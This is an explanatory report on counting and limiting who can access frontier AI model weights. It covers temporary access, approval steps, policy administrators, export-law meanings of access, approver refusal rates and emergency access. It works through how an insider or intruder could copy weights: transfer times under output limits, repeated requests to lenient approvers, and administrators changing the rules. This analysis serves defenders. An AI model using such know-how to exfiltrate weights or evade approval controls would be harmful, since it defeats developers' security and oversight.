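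Copies of the weights last longest after access ends. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can move a 1-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes two hours and 13 minutes, slightly longer than Ruth's activation. But RAND advises developers to plan for copies compressed to a tenth of the size, which would take only 13 minutes at that speed. Cutting activations from eight hours to two therefore does little to stop a thief with a fast connection.

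Developers need other controls to stop the copying. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments where it keeps weights. In May 2025 it called these limits preliminary and said it expected them eventually to be low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It also blocks employees from writing weights to cloud storage outside its own perimeter. OpenAI's research environment allows outgoing traffic only to approved internet addresses.

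These controls deal with copies that leave the company, but a copy that stays inside can also undo the restriction. Suppose Ruth makes every request properly, but copies the weights into a shared folder to test her repair and forgets to delete them. If 40 colleagues can read that folder, they all have standing access to the weights, and the request system has no record of it.

### Accounts that skip the sequence

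Some accounts that read weights can't follow these steps because they belong to programs. The servers that answer customers' questions must load the model at any hour, and a program can't tap a security key or justify a request to a colleague. Microsoft's system therefore lets administrators assign roles to programs as well as people. If a developer removes every person's standing access but some programs keep theirs, the engineers who can change what those programs do still have an indirect route to the weights.

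Both developers also make exceptions for people. OpenAI says that research sometimes requires exceptions and that it adds other safeguards to compensate. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. The existence of these exceptions qualifies its statement that any employee who needs the weights must go through two-party control.

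OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges", two years after it described AccessManager. Anthropic announced a reduction the same month, more than a year after it described two-party control. Neither company gave figures. A company that is still reducing standing privileges has some left, so having a request system is poor evidence that it has none.

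OpenAI's 2024 post describes its research environment, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* promises multi-party approval for unreleased weights. Once OpenAI releases a model, copies run on the servers that customers use. Neither document says whether the engineers who maintain those servers go through the same approval.

### The people who can change the rules

Suppose a company has dealt with all of this, and no person has standing access to the weights. Omar, an imaginary colleague of Ruth's, runs the permission system. He has no role that can read the weights and is not eligible for one. If his powers are broad enough, he can make himself eligible, switch off the approval requirement, activate the role, copy the files and restore the settings in one morning. Zero standing privilege describes permissions over the weights, so it does not cover Omar's standing permission to change the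 access rules.

PIM divides this power among several kinds of policy administrator. For roles in Entra, Global Administrators and Privileged Role Administrators decide who is eligible and who approves. They can also turn off the emails that PIM sends when someone changes an assignment or activates a role, so Omar might be able to stop those alerts as well. For resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, such as storage accounts, the power belongs instead to subscription administrators, resource owners and holders of a role called User Access Administrator. Privileged Role Administrators can't see those assignments by default. A developer that keeps its weights in Azure and counts only its Entra administrators would therefore miss the people who decide who can get access to the weights.

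Others can weaken the process without changing who is eligible. If a company uses separate login rules to require a particular device or security key at activation, anyone who manages those rules can change or remove the requirement, and Microsoft tells customers to treat these people as highly privileged. If nobody has written such a rule, PIM requires a second proof of identity instead, but it does not do this if someone has written the rule and then switched it off.

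Most policy administrators can be put on temporary access too, so that Omar must ask before he can edit the rules. But somebody must still decide who may become an administrator. PIM also blocks the removal of the last active Global Administrator or the last active Privileged Role Administrator, so that a customer can't lock itself out of its own system. At least one account therefore keeps permanent power over the rules.

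A developer can instead prevent anyone from using this power alone. OpenAI defines its infrastructure in code, and more than one person must approve a change before it takes effect. Software then enforces the expected configuration, usually several times a day, so a setting that Omar altered by hand would probably revert within hours. A few hours may still be enough for a theft, as the transfer times above show. OpenAI doesn't say whether AccessManager's own policies are part of this code.

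Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to its security infrastructure code and assigns the critical parts of that code to designated teams. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. By August 2026, Anthropic was also using automated review to check infrastructure code changes before they took effect.

If a second engineer must approve each change to the access rules, an attacker has to recruit or deceive that reviewer. If ten engineers can each propose changes and approve one another's, any of 45 pairs could give themselves access to the weights. These engineers include people whose titles don't mention administration. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes a team that designs and builds the systems protecting model weights across several clouds. An engineer on such a team may never need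 to read a weights file, but a flaw they write into the permission software, by accident or on purpose, could let someone else read one without requesting access.

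## Deciding whom to count, with a worked example

A developer with a request system has a list of who is allowed to do what and a log of who got access and when. From these records it can work out several headcounts, all of them correct. For the imaginary company below, the largest is more than 16 times the smallest.

### Five measures and their formulas

Take a period of *T* hours, and let *hᵢ* be the number of those hours during which person *i* had a permission in force.

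| Measure | Formula | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Standing count, *S* | Number of people with standing access on a given date | How many people can read the weights at any hour without asking |
| Potential count, *N* | Number of people who are standing holders, eligible people, emergency custodians or policy administrators on a given date, each counted once | How many people could get to the weights |
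| Period count, *P* | Number of people with *hᵢ* > 0 | How many people held access at some time in the period |
| Access-hours, *H* | Sum of all *hᵢ* | How much access people held in total |
| Momentary count, *M* | *H* / *T* | How many people held access at a typical instant |

Overlapping hours count once, so if Ruth has one activation from ten to two and another from noon to four, she held access for six hours. A standing holder who also activates a role adds no hours, because that person's hours already equal *T*. When someone gives up an activation early, the developer should use the actual end time.

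The standing and potential counts describe a single date, while the other three measures cover a period. An engineer who had access in January and left the company in February belongs in the period count for the quarter but not in the potential count for the end of March. The period count can therefore exceed the potential count when many people leave.

The potential count includes policy administrators even if company rules forbid them to give themselves access. Omar's employer would presumably dismiss him for making himself eligible, but the software permits it, and a company rule wouldn't stop someone intent on stealing the weights. The count excludes anyone who would need to exploit a software flaw, because it covers only routes the software permits. It also excludes people whose only role is approver, because they can approve Ruth's access but not their own.

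The potential count needs a limit, since anyone in the company could ask to become eligible. A workable rule is to count a person if the current settings let them request access, use an emergency route or change the settings. This excludes a salesperson who would first have to persuade Omar to add them to the list. If the settings let every employee request access, the count includes the whole company.

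### Ninety days at one company

Suppose Ruth and Omar's employer counts who has access over 90 days, or 2,160 hours. Nobody joins, leaves or changes role, and each person has one account. The groups include contractors and exclude programs.

| Group | People | Overlap with other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standing holders | 12 | |
| Other eligible people | 180 | |
| Emergency custodians, who can use the break-glass route | 4 | 2 are standing holders |
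| Policy administrators | 6 | 1 is an eligible person |

Of the 180 eligible people, 45, including Ruth, asked for access during the period. Together they made 300 activations of four hours each. The other 135 never asked, and nobody used the emergency route.

The **standing count** is 12.

The **potential count** is 199. Adding up the four groups gives 202, but that total includes two custodians and one administrator twice. Without the duplicates, the sum is 12 + 180 + 2 + 5.

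The **period count** is 57, which includes the 12 standing holders and the 45 people who activated access. It excludes the two custodians without standing access because this example treats their emergency credentials as a way to get access, not as access itself.

For **access-hours**, the standing holders contribute 12 × 2,160 = 25,920 and the activations contribute 300 × 4 = 1,200, which makes 27,120.

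The **momentary count** is 27,120 / 2,160, or about 12.6.

The 12 standing holders account for 96 percent of the access-hours. The 300 activations add a little over half a person to the momentary count. If the standing holders gave up their permanent permissions and requested access as often as the 45 others, each would hold it for about 27 hours in the quarter. The momentary count would then fall from 12.6 to 0.7, but the potential count would still be 199.

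The momentary count is an average over all hours, including nights and weekends. If people activated access only during 64 eight-hour working days, about 14.3 people would hold access at a typical moment of the working day, and 12 at any other time.

### Matching each number to a thief

The potential count is the right one for measuring the threat of an employee stealing the weights, because an employee who decides to steal them can request access. The length of the activation hardly matters, since copying the weights can take minutes and Ruth has four hours. A foreign intelligence service looking for someone to bribe also has 199 candidates, not 57, because someone who has never requested access can start doing so after taking the money.

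An outsider who wants the weights immediately must hijack an account whose permission is active at that moment. The 180 eligible people held access for 1,200 of a possible 388,800 hours, so on average their accounts had an active permission about 0.3 percent of the time. One standing account is therefore as useful to this thief as about 324 eligible ones. The momentary count measures this threat, and the standing count is close to the momentary count as long as activations are few and short.

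Many intruders are more patient than that. One who controls Ruth's laptop can wait until she obtains access for her own work. The number of accounts that would serve this intruder is a period count, taken over the time the intruder can stay hidden. Suppose the 45 people ask equally often and at random times. Each then makes 300/45, or about 6.7, activations in 2,160 hours, and an intruder who waits *L* hours would find an open permission in about

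12 + 45 × (1 − e^(−6.7 × (*L* + 4) / 2,160))

accounts. The four extra hours are there because an activation that began up to four hours before the intruder arrived is still running.

| How long the intruder can wait | Accounts that would give access to the weights |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 12.6 |
| One day | 16 |
| One week | 31 |
| 30 days | 52 |
| 90 days | 57 |

The momentary count and the 90-day period count are therefore two ends of one scale, and the point that matters depends on how quickly the company detects intruders. If it usually finds them within a day, temporary access protects it almost as well as the momentary count suggests, but most of that protection is gone if they can stay for a month. For the same reason, a period count means little unless the length of the period is given.

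An intruder can also file a request in Ruth's name. Every account on the potential list is therefore of some use to an intruder, so 199 is the upper limit for outsiders as well.

The period count is also useful after a theft. If investigators learn that someone used an ordinary permission to copy the weights during the quarter, they have 57 accounts to examine. If they also know exactly when the weights were copied, they might have only 13 or 14.

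Access-hours are the momentary count multiplied by the length of the period. They are easier to divide up, for instance to show that one team holds most of the access. They suit risks that grow with every hour a permission is open, such as accidental deletion or malicious software that strikes at random. They are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate theft, because theft takes minutes.

### The case for counting everyone who can ask

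The argument for a headline figure of 199 is that someone who wants to steal the weights can request access and may give a convincing reason. On this view, the 135 people who never activated access pose no less risk than the 45 who did, because they may just have had no broken files to repair that quarter. Anthropic reasons similarly when it includes people who can request access among the insiders it does not promise to stop.

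The potential count is also hard to reduce without improving security, because a developer can lower it only by removing someone's route to the weights. The period count, by contrast, falls whenever fewer engineers happen to use their access in a quarter.

The potential count's weakness is that it treats the 12 people with standing access the same as the 135 who are eligible for access but have never read the weights. A company that published only this number would get no credit for moving people from standing to temporary access, even though the move protects it well against hijacked accounts. Publishing only this number might even do harm. Suppose the company removes the 135 unused eligibilities and, to save the remaining engineers trouble, gives the 45 regular users standing access. If the eligible policy administrator is one of the 45, the potential count drops from 199 to 64, which looks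 like a great improvement, but the momentary count rises from 12.6 to 57.

A broad count is useful even at a company where anyone may file a request, though some would also object that it is meaningless there because it equals the number of staff. If 3,000 people can ask an approver for the weights, the company depends heavily on its approvers, and an outsider told only that 12 people have standing access would not guess this.

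### The case for counting only people who held access

The opposite view is that a request reveals nothing about the weights until somebody grants it. If an approver turns Ruth down, she has learned no more about them than the salesperson has. On this view, the company should report the 57 people who held access and leave out the 142 who didn't. This count also uses only recorded events, so nobody has to judge what Ruth might do.

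US export law works similarly. The Export Administration Regulations control what people may send abroad, including technical knowledge and software. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, don't count as foreign. An American company that employs foreign engineers must therefore know when one of them has received controlled technology, an event the regulations call a "release".

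The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" to technology or software is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. Three comments on the draft complained that the definition did not make this explicit enough. BIS declined to add anything, saying that its intent was clear and that more words would only complicate the text. The statement about potential access is therefore in the explanation that accompanies the rule, while the definition, in BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, refers to inspection that "reveals" technology. That wording was still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*.

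For arms exports, the State Department once took something like the broader view, which counts everyone who can ask for access. The law firm Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-Export, Retransfer* explains that the department had long treated a foreigner's theoretical access to controlled data as an export. In September 2016 the department changed course and confirmed that a release happens only if the person actually accesses the data.

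Suppose Ruth is a British citizen on a work visa and the weights are technology that requires an export license for Britain. On days when she is eligible to activate her role but doesn't, no export has occurred under the law. If she activates it and reads the file, a release has probably occurred. By the same reasoning, no export has occurred when a foreign colleague has standing access but never opens the file.

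The export test is therefore narrower than the period count, which includes everyone who held a permission whether or not they used it. If seven of the 12 standing holders never opened the weights during the quarter, at most 50 of the 57 people would meet the test for a release, even if all 57 were foreign. Export law would then support reporting 50 or fewer, not 57. That number is too low for anyone concerned about theft, because an intruder can use a standing permission that its owner has forgotten.

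The government's guidance uses the word "access" in two senses. In questions and answers issued with the 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that merely giving foreigners access to controlled technology does not trigger a license requirement, which depends on whether anything was released. A few pages later, it says that access by a British employee to data on an American server is a release. The two answers agree only if "access" means the ability to look in the first and the act of looking in the second. Developers' claims about who "has access" to weights have the same ambiguity.

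It makes sense for the law to apply only after the event, because it determines whether a company has broken a rule and may face a penalty, and punishing a company for something that never took place would be harsh. A headcount is used to judge the chance of a future theft, so the people who could act next month matter as much as those who acted last month.

Export officials also look ahead when they want to prevent a release. Whoever uses a password to obtain controlled technology causes the release, and the Bureau of Industry and Security does not blame the unwitting victim of a hack. But it treats a person who hands over a password, knowing that this will lead to an unlicensed release, as having released the technology. The Bureau also advises a company that plans to share secret research with a university to ask beforehand about the nationality of the foreigners who *will have* access,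 which requires a list of people who have not yet seen the research.

### What the June 2026 order meant by access

On June 12, 2026, the US government restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as covering "all access" by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Such an order would seem to need a definition of access, which might have settled whether an engineer who is eligible for access counts as having it.

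News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the main sentence of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. He required a license before any export, re-export or transfer of the models, including deemed exports, to any "foreign person" anywhere, and did not use the word "access" in that sentence. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in Harvard Law Review, the letter covered both "sending or taking" a model out of the country and "release of the model" to a foreign national. The letter's scope therefore depends partly on the 2016 meaning of "release".

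Lawyers then disagreed about whether letting a customer put questions to a model counts as releasing it to that customer. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that it does not, because the customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. It compares using a model to cloud computing, which the regulations treat as a service outside their scope. The essay anticipates the government replying that use may gradually give away what the weights contain, since someone can train another model on the answers to a huge number of questions, a method called distillation. It responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

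In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished three things the order might control: the weights, dangerous answers from the model, or any use of the model at all. He considered the weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. A control on weights alone would affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Ordinary customers would be unaffected because the files stay on Anthropic's servers.

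These readings produce very different headcounts. Suppose that 30 of the 199 people on the example company's list of potential access are foreign nationals, and that 10 of those 30 held access during the quarter. If an order forbids releasing weights to foreign nationals, and potential access does not count as release, the company released weights to at most 10 of them. A cautious company would still have to prevent all 30 from gaining access. If the order forbids foreign nationals from using the model at all, it also covers every foreign customer, perhaps millions of people who have no way to access the weights.

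Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, Rozenshtein explains, it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. As with the university, a party that has to prevent a release ends up controlling potential access, however the law defines a release.

Two weeks later the government relaxed the order without clarifying the term. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American institutions could again receive Mythos 5. Lutnick's new letter exempted foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but did not distinguish people who handle weights from people who only use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 was still restricted. The government lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, according to Miller's *Trump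 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The order was an emergency measure aimed mainly at use, and it lasted 18 days, so it is no precedent for counting people with access to weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the legal question as still open. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that the field cannot agree on what access means for different groups, so a developer that publishes a headcount has to define access itself.

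### The case for reporting both

The remaining option is to publish two numbers, one for people who could get access and one for people who have it. The argument for this is that no single number works for both threats, and the worked example supports it.

| Arrangement | Potential count | Period count | Momentary count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company as described | 199 | 57 | 12.6 |
| The 12 standing holders request access like the others | 199 | 57 | 0.7 |
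| The 135 people who never asked lose their eligibility | 64 | 57 | 12.6 |
| Activations last two hours instead of four | 199 | 57 | 12.3 |

Ending standing access helps a great deal against a hijacker who must act quickly, but this benefit shows up only in the momentary count. Removing unused eligibility cuts the number of possible insiders by two thirds, which changes only the potential count. The period count stays the same in all of these cases. Shorter activations barely change anything, because activations account for so few of the hours.

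Whether this company meets RAND's level 3 caps depends on which count it uses. If everyone counted could copy the weights, the cap would be 20, so a count of 12 would be within it but counts of 57 and 199 would exceed it. If they could only run code under tight output limits, the cap would be 100, and only the count of 199 would exceed it. A company that may choose its count after seeing the cap can nearly always find one that fits. The potential count is the safest one to use for a cap, because RAND aims to limit how many people might steal the weights.

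Two numbers can still leave a reader unsure which company is safer. A competitor where 60 people have standing access and nobody else can get access to the weights would have fewer potential insiders than the company in the worked example (60 against 199) but more open accounts (60 against 12.6).

Let *a* be the chance per year that any one person on the potential list steals the weights, and *b* the chance per year that an outsider steals them through one permission that is open all the time. If both chances are small, the yearly risk is roughly 199*a* + 12.6*b* at the worked company and 60*a* + 60*b* at the competitor. The worked company is safer if *b* is more than about 2.9 times *a*, so readers who worry mostly about stolen accounts will prefer it, while those who worry mostly about spies on the staff will prefer the competitor. Any single score that ranks the two companies assumes something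 about *a* and *b*, and publishing both counts lets readers make their own assumptions.

The potential count should be paired with the momentary count, even though the standing count is simpler. A company could abolish standing access on paper by letting its 12 permanent holders activate their role for 24 hours every morning without approval. The standing count would fall to zero, but the momentary count would stay at 12.6. The standing count is still a useful check because anyone who can see the list of permissions can verify it without going through a log.

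A developer might publish both numbers but put only the smaller one in the headline. Newspapers would then report that "about 13 people" have access, and few readers would see the 199. If there is room for only one number, it should be the potential count. No other headcount can exceed it when staffing is stable, so a reader who misunderstands it will overestimate the danger.

The comparison with the competitor also assumes that every potential insider at the worked company is as dangerous as one with standing access. If approvers refused half of the thieves who asked for access, the 180 eligible people would add only about as much insider risk as 90 people with standing access. The worked company would then be safer if *b* were even slightly larger than *a*. The better its approvers are at refusing thieves, the more its count of 199 overstates the danger.

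## Judging how much an approval step restrains people

At the company in the worked example, 12 people have permanent access to the weights and another 180 can request access. How much less dangerous the 180 are depends on what can stop a request before access begins. An approver may refuse it, or someone may notice it and step in.

The table compares three arrangements, with illustrative waiting times.

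| Who approves Ruth's request | Wait | What could lead to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Software, automatically | Seconds | Ruth is not on the list, or fails a rule such as "must be on call" |
| A teammate | Minutes | The teammate knows that nothing is broken |
| Someone outside the team, such as a security officer | Hours | The reason is weak, or doesn't fit Ruth's job |

If the software approves everyone on the list, all 180 people pose the same insider threat as people with standing access. Software can also check conditions, such as whether Ruth has an open fault assigned to her. A thief on the staff can wait for a real fault, but will have fewer opportunities.

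A teammate is well placed to know whether a file really failed to load, but shares Ruth's deadlines and may need her approval next week. Someone outside the team has less reason to be obliging, but usually knows less. Groll (2025) gives an example from a large European company's access review, a periodic check in which reviewers decide which permissions people should keep. A system administrator approved four permissions belonging to two employees, not having been told that both had left the company. Their manager, who was reviewing the rest of their permissions, removed all of those because the employees had left.

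### Delay without scrutiny

Suppose every request waits four hours in a queue and is then approved without anyone reading it. An employee who plans to steal the weights can file a request at nine and start copying at one, so the wait only delays the theft.

A wait is riskier for an intruder in Ruth's account, because the security team may discover the intrusion before the wait ends. If the team takes 24 hours on average and is equally likely to find the intruder in any hour until it does, the chance that it finds the intruder during a wait of *D* hours is 1 − e^(−*D*/24). That is 0.3 percent for a wait of five minutes, 15 percent for four hours and 63 percent for a day. The company can make much better use of the delay by messaging Ruth that her account has requested access, since she will know that she didn't ask. If Ruth is the thief, the message is useless, and someone else has to notice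 that her request is odd.

Scrutiny can be quick. A teammate who knows that the loading software is working can take seconds to refuse a request that claims it is broken, whereas a four-hour wait may mean only that the approver was in meetings.

### What repeated requests do to a strict approver

Let *r* be the chance that an approver refuses an unjustified request. A thief who asks once gets access with probability 1 − *r*. If the thief asks *n* times, and each request independently has the same chance of refusal, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − *r*ⁿ.

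| Share of unjustified requests refused | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 90 percent | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 99 percent | 1% | 3% | 10% |

If an approver refuses nine out of ten unjustified requests and each thief asks only once, the 180 eligible people add as much insider risk as 18 people with standing access. If each thief can ask ten times, the 180 eligible people add as much risk as 117 people with standing access.

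This assumes that a refusal has no consequences. Suppose instead that each refusal leads, with probability *s*, to an investigation that stops the thief. A thief who keeps asking until approved or stopped gets access with probability (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* + *rs*). For the approver who refuses 90 percent of requests, that is 100 percent if the company investigates no refusals, 53 percent if it investigates one in ten, 18 percent if it investigates half and 10 percent if it investigates all of them.

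Attempts are not fully independent. An approver who has just turned Ruth down will probably look harder at her next request. But Ruth also learns from a refusal how to give a better reason, and she may be able to choose a more lenient approver or ask when that person is on duty.

The strength of an approval step also depends on how many people can approve a request and how many of them must agree. If two people each refuse 90 percent of unjustified requests and either can grant one, a thief who asks both succeeds 19 percent of the time. If both must agree, the thief succeeds 1 percent of the time. A company that adds approvers so that someone is always available may weaken the control without noticing. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reported that about 1 percent of users accept a login prompt on the first try when it asks them only to tap "approve". If any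 of 100 approvers could grant a request for weights, and they were as careless as those users, a thief who asked each of them once would have a 63 percent chance of getting approval.

### How many grants a theft needs

Someone with a fast connection can copy a model's weights with a single grant of access. Limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic applies to the systems that hold its weights, can prevent this.

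If the weights take up 2 terabytes and data can leave at no more than 50 megabytes a second, copying them takes at least 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. A four-hour grant allows time to copy only 720 gigabytes, so a thief must renew it twice. An eight-hour grant needs one renewal, and a 24-hour grant needs none. The next table adds lower speed limits and a copy compressed to a tenth of the size.

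| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes | Four-hour grants needed | Time for 200 gigabytes | Four-hour grants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 megabytes a second | 11 hours | 3 | 1.1 hours | 1 |
| 5 megabytes a second | 4.6 days | 28 | 11 hours | 3 |
| 0.5 megabytes a second | 46 days | 278 | 4.6 days | 28 |

Each renewal gives an approver another chance to refuse. If approvers refuse half of all unjustified requests and any refusal ends the theft, a thief who needs three grants succeeds 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a thief who needs one. In practice, the second and third requests are probably more likely to be approved, because "the repair isn't finished" is a believable reason. If the software renews grants without asking anyone, the thief has to persuade an approver only once.

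The calculation also assumes that Ruth can't leave a copy elsewhere inside the company during her first grant and send it out slowly afterwards.

An insider who wants to steal the weights may not need to make a false request. In the worked example, the eligible people who used their access held it for about 27 hours each in the quarter. At 50 megabytes a second, that is enough time to take out 4.8 terabytes, or more than two full copies. All of this could happen during repairs that any approver would rightly allow, so better approvers would not prevent it. A monthly output allowance like the one RAND suggests could, as long as it is well below the size of a compressed copy.

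### How carefully approvers look

No AI developer appears to have published how often its approvers refuse requests for weights, so the evidence comes from other kinds of approval, where approval rates are very high. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) reports that judges in Utah approve 93 percent of search warrant applications on first submission, based on more than 33,000 applications. In the access review that Groll studied, 855 reviewers faced 71,464 decisions. They kept 93.9 percent of the permissions, removed 1.2 percent and left the rest undecided. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 percent of its requests to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

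A high approval rate doesn't prove that approvers are careless, because a perfect approver would grant 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were justified. To estimate *r*, an investigator has to know which requests were unjustified.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people stop reading as the prompts pile up. Users are more critical of larger decisions, and reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

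Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not protecting their own systems. An approver at the example company would see about five requests per working day, rather than 50 in one sitting. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so approval by software is not always weaker than approval by a person. But those commands were plainly dangerous, and a thief would make a request for weights look routine.

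For company permissions, the nearest thing to a refusal rate combines two figures. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium and large organizations is unnecessary, and the average answer was 22.8 percent. If that held at Groll's company, the reviewers, who removed 1.2 percent of permissions, caught at most about one unnecessary permission in 19. This estimate is rough because the 22.8 percent is an expert guess about organizations in general. The evidence that some approvals were wrong is firmer. Groll and his coauthors wrote a program that flagged 33 suspicious approvals in one large application, and the company's experts confirmed 30 as mistakes. The program flagged only the most suspicious cases, so the total number of mistakes is unknown.

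Reviewers do much better when they have the information they need. Baumer and colleagues asked 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, to review 160 permissions in an imaginary marketing department. Half of the permissions were unjustified, and a short description of each team's work was enough to identify them. Participants took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per decision, and removed roughly three quarters of the unjustified permissions.

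The same experiment gives a reason not to judge approvers by how often they refuse. For one group, the software preselected "reject" for every permission. These participants removed more permissions than a group with nothing preselected, but nearly all the extra permissions they removed were ones people needed. Both groups kept about the same number of unjustified permissions.

These estimates give a sense of the range, though none of them is about model weights. The last column assumes that each thief in the worked example asks for approval once.

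| Setting | Unjustified requests or permissions refused | Standing holders who would add as much insider risk as the 180 eligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Company access review, based on experts' guess | 5 percent | 171 |
| Coding prompts with a planted dangerous command | 13.6 percent | 156 |
| Students with a description of each team's work | 76 percent | 43 |

Independence and legal training don't guarantee a close reading either. The Utah judges are independent of the police and nearly all have law degrees, yet their median review took three minutes, and they opened, read and approved one application in ten within a minute. De Figueiredo and colleagues could not measure the quality of the applications, and they accept that officers may have learned to submit only sound ones. They also point out that the judges regularly deny applications, so they don't approve everything automatically.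 About 10 percent of applications failed at first, because a judge denied them or the officer withdrew them, but 70 percent of those later succeeded. Officers submitted one application 17 times. The researchers also found strong signs that officers time their submissions around shift changes to get a particular judge, much as Ruth might wait for a lenient approver.

### What slow approval costs

A developer could respond by sending every request to an independent reviewer who takes four hours to answer. For the 300 activations in the worked example, the waits would total 1,200 hours in the quarter. Engineers can do other work while they wait, but a model that won't load may be unavailable to customers the whole time.

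The delay also changes what people ask for. If Ruth expects to wait four hours whenever a fault returns, she will request the longest grant available and keep it open after the repair. If all 300 activations lengthened from four hours to 24 without overlapping, the momentary count would rise from 12.6 to 15.3. She may also ask her manager for standing access, or use the emergency route for faults that aren't emergencies.

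Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *How Users Bypass Access Control*, studied the experiences of 118 people in a multinational company and found that some staff got around the controls. They concluded that problems with permissions significantly reduced both productivity and security. The main causes of these problems included long waits for changes and inexperienced decision makers. Bartsch and Sasse recommend simpler procedures for changing permissions, and advise companies to treat password-sharing as a sign that the existing procedure isn't working. Password-sharing is particularly bad for a headcount because two people use a permission that the log records as one person's.

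In a more recent survey by CyberArk, which sells access-control software, 63 percent of respondents said that employees bypass controls to move faster, and 66 percent said that traditional reviews of powerful permissions delay projects. Only 1 percent of organizations had fully adopted just-in-time access. SC Media reports that the survey covered 500 US professionals and that 91 percent of organizations keep at least half of their powerful permissions switched on all the time. CyberArk benefits if current practice looks poor, but the finding about bypassed controls fits what Bartsch and Sasse saw.

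People often remove an obstacle when they can. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the approval prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Ruth can't switch off her company's approval step, but the policy administrators can, and they will hear the complaints. Even a compulsory field achieves little once people resent it. A specialist interviewed by Baumer and colleagues recalled that when one company required a written note for each permission under review, a user filled every note with question marks.

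A reasonable compromise is to make the wait depend on what the permission allows. If a role can read one model on a server with tight limits on outgoing data, a teammate could approve it within minutes. A role that can copy weights elsewhere could require a second approver from outside the team, since few repairs need it and a short delay does less harm. Approvers would also face few demanding decisions, which should help them stay attentive.

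### Four figures to request with the headcount

Suppose the example company received 320 requests in the quarter. Software approved 200 of them in about five seconds each. People decided the other 120, approving 100 and refusing 20. Of the 300 resulting activations, 90 began less than an hour after an earlier grant to the same engineer ended.

| Figure | At this company | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
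| Median delay before a grant | 5 seconds overall, 40 minutes when a person decides | How much of the wait does the approver spend on the request? |
| Refusal rate | 6 percent of all requests, 17 percent of those a person decides | How many refused requests succeeded later, and how many did anyone investigate? |
| Share of grants approved automatically | 67 percent | What does the software check first? |
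| Renewal rate | 30 percent | Does each renewal need a new approval? |

The company could truthfully say that its approvers take 40 minutes and refuse one request in six, even though two thirds of its grants never reach them. If 14 of the 20 refused requests succeeded when the engineers tried again, only six refusals kept anyone out. The renewal rate helps show whether grants are too short for the work or some people have access almost continuously.

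All four figures come from ordinary requests, nearly all of them honest, so they don't measure how often approvers would stop a thief. To find out, the developer can have trusted staff submit false requests without warning the approvers, and publish how many the approvers refuse. If they refuse all of 20 false requests, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that they would approve no more than 14 percent of such requests. With 60 refusals in a row, that limit falls to 5 percent. The false requests should be as convincing as Ruth could make them, with a plausible fault, a ticket number and a reason the work can't wait.

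## Counting people who hold emergency access

An approval step works only while the approvers can answer and the permission software and network are running. If any of these is unavailable at two in the morning, Ruth can't get in, even with a good reason. A company can accept that or set up a break-glass procedure that skips normal approval. Such a procedure may add only a few people to the headcount, but no approver can refuse them access.

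### How a company locks itself out

On October 4, 2021, Facebook lost its normal and backup access to its data centers at the same time. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that someone doing routine maintenance had run a command to check the capacity of its backbone, the private network that links its data centers. The command disconnected all of them, and a bug stopped the software that should have blocked it. The servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook then became unreachable, which broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate.

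Facebook also had an "out-of-band" network, a separate connection to its equipment for use when the main one fails. That network was down too, so the company sent engineers to the data centers. The repair took longer because the buildings are hard to enter and the machines inside are hard to modify, even with physical access. According to Communications of the ACM, the outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and ended that evening.

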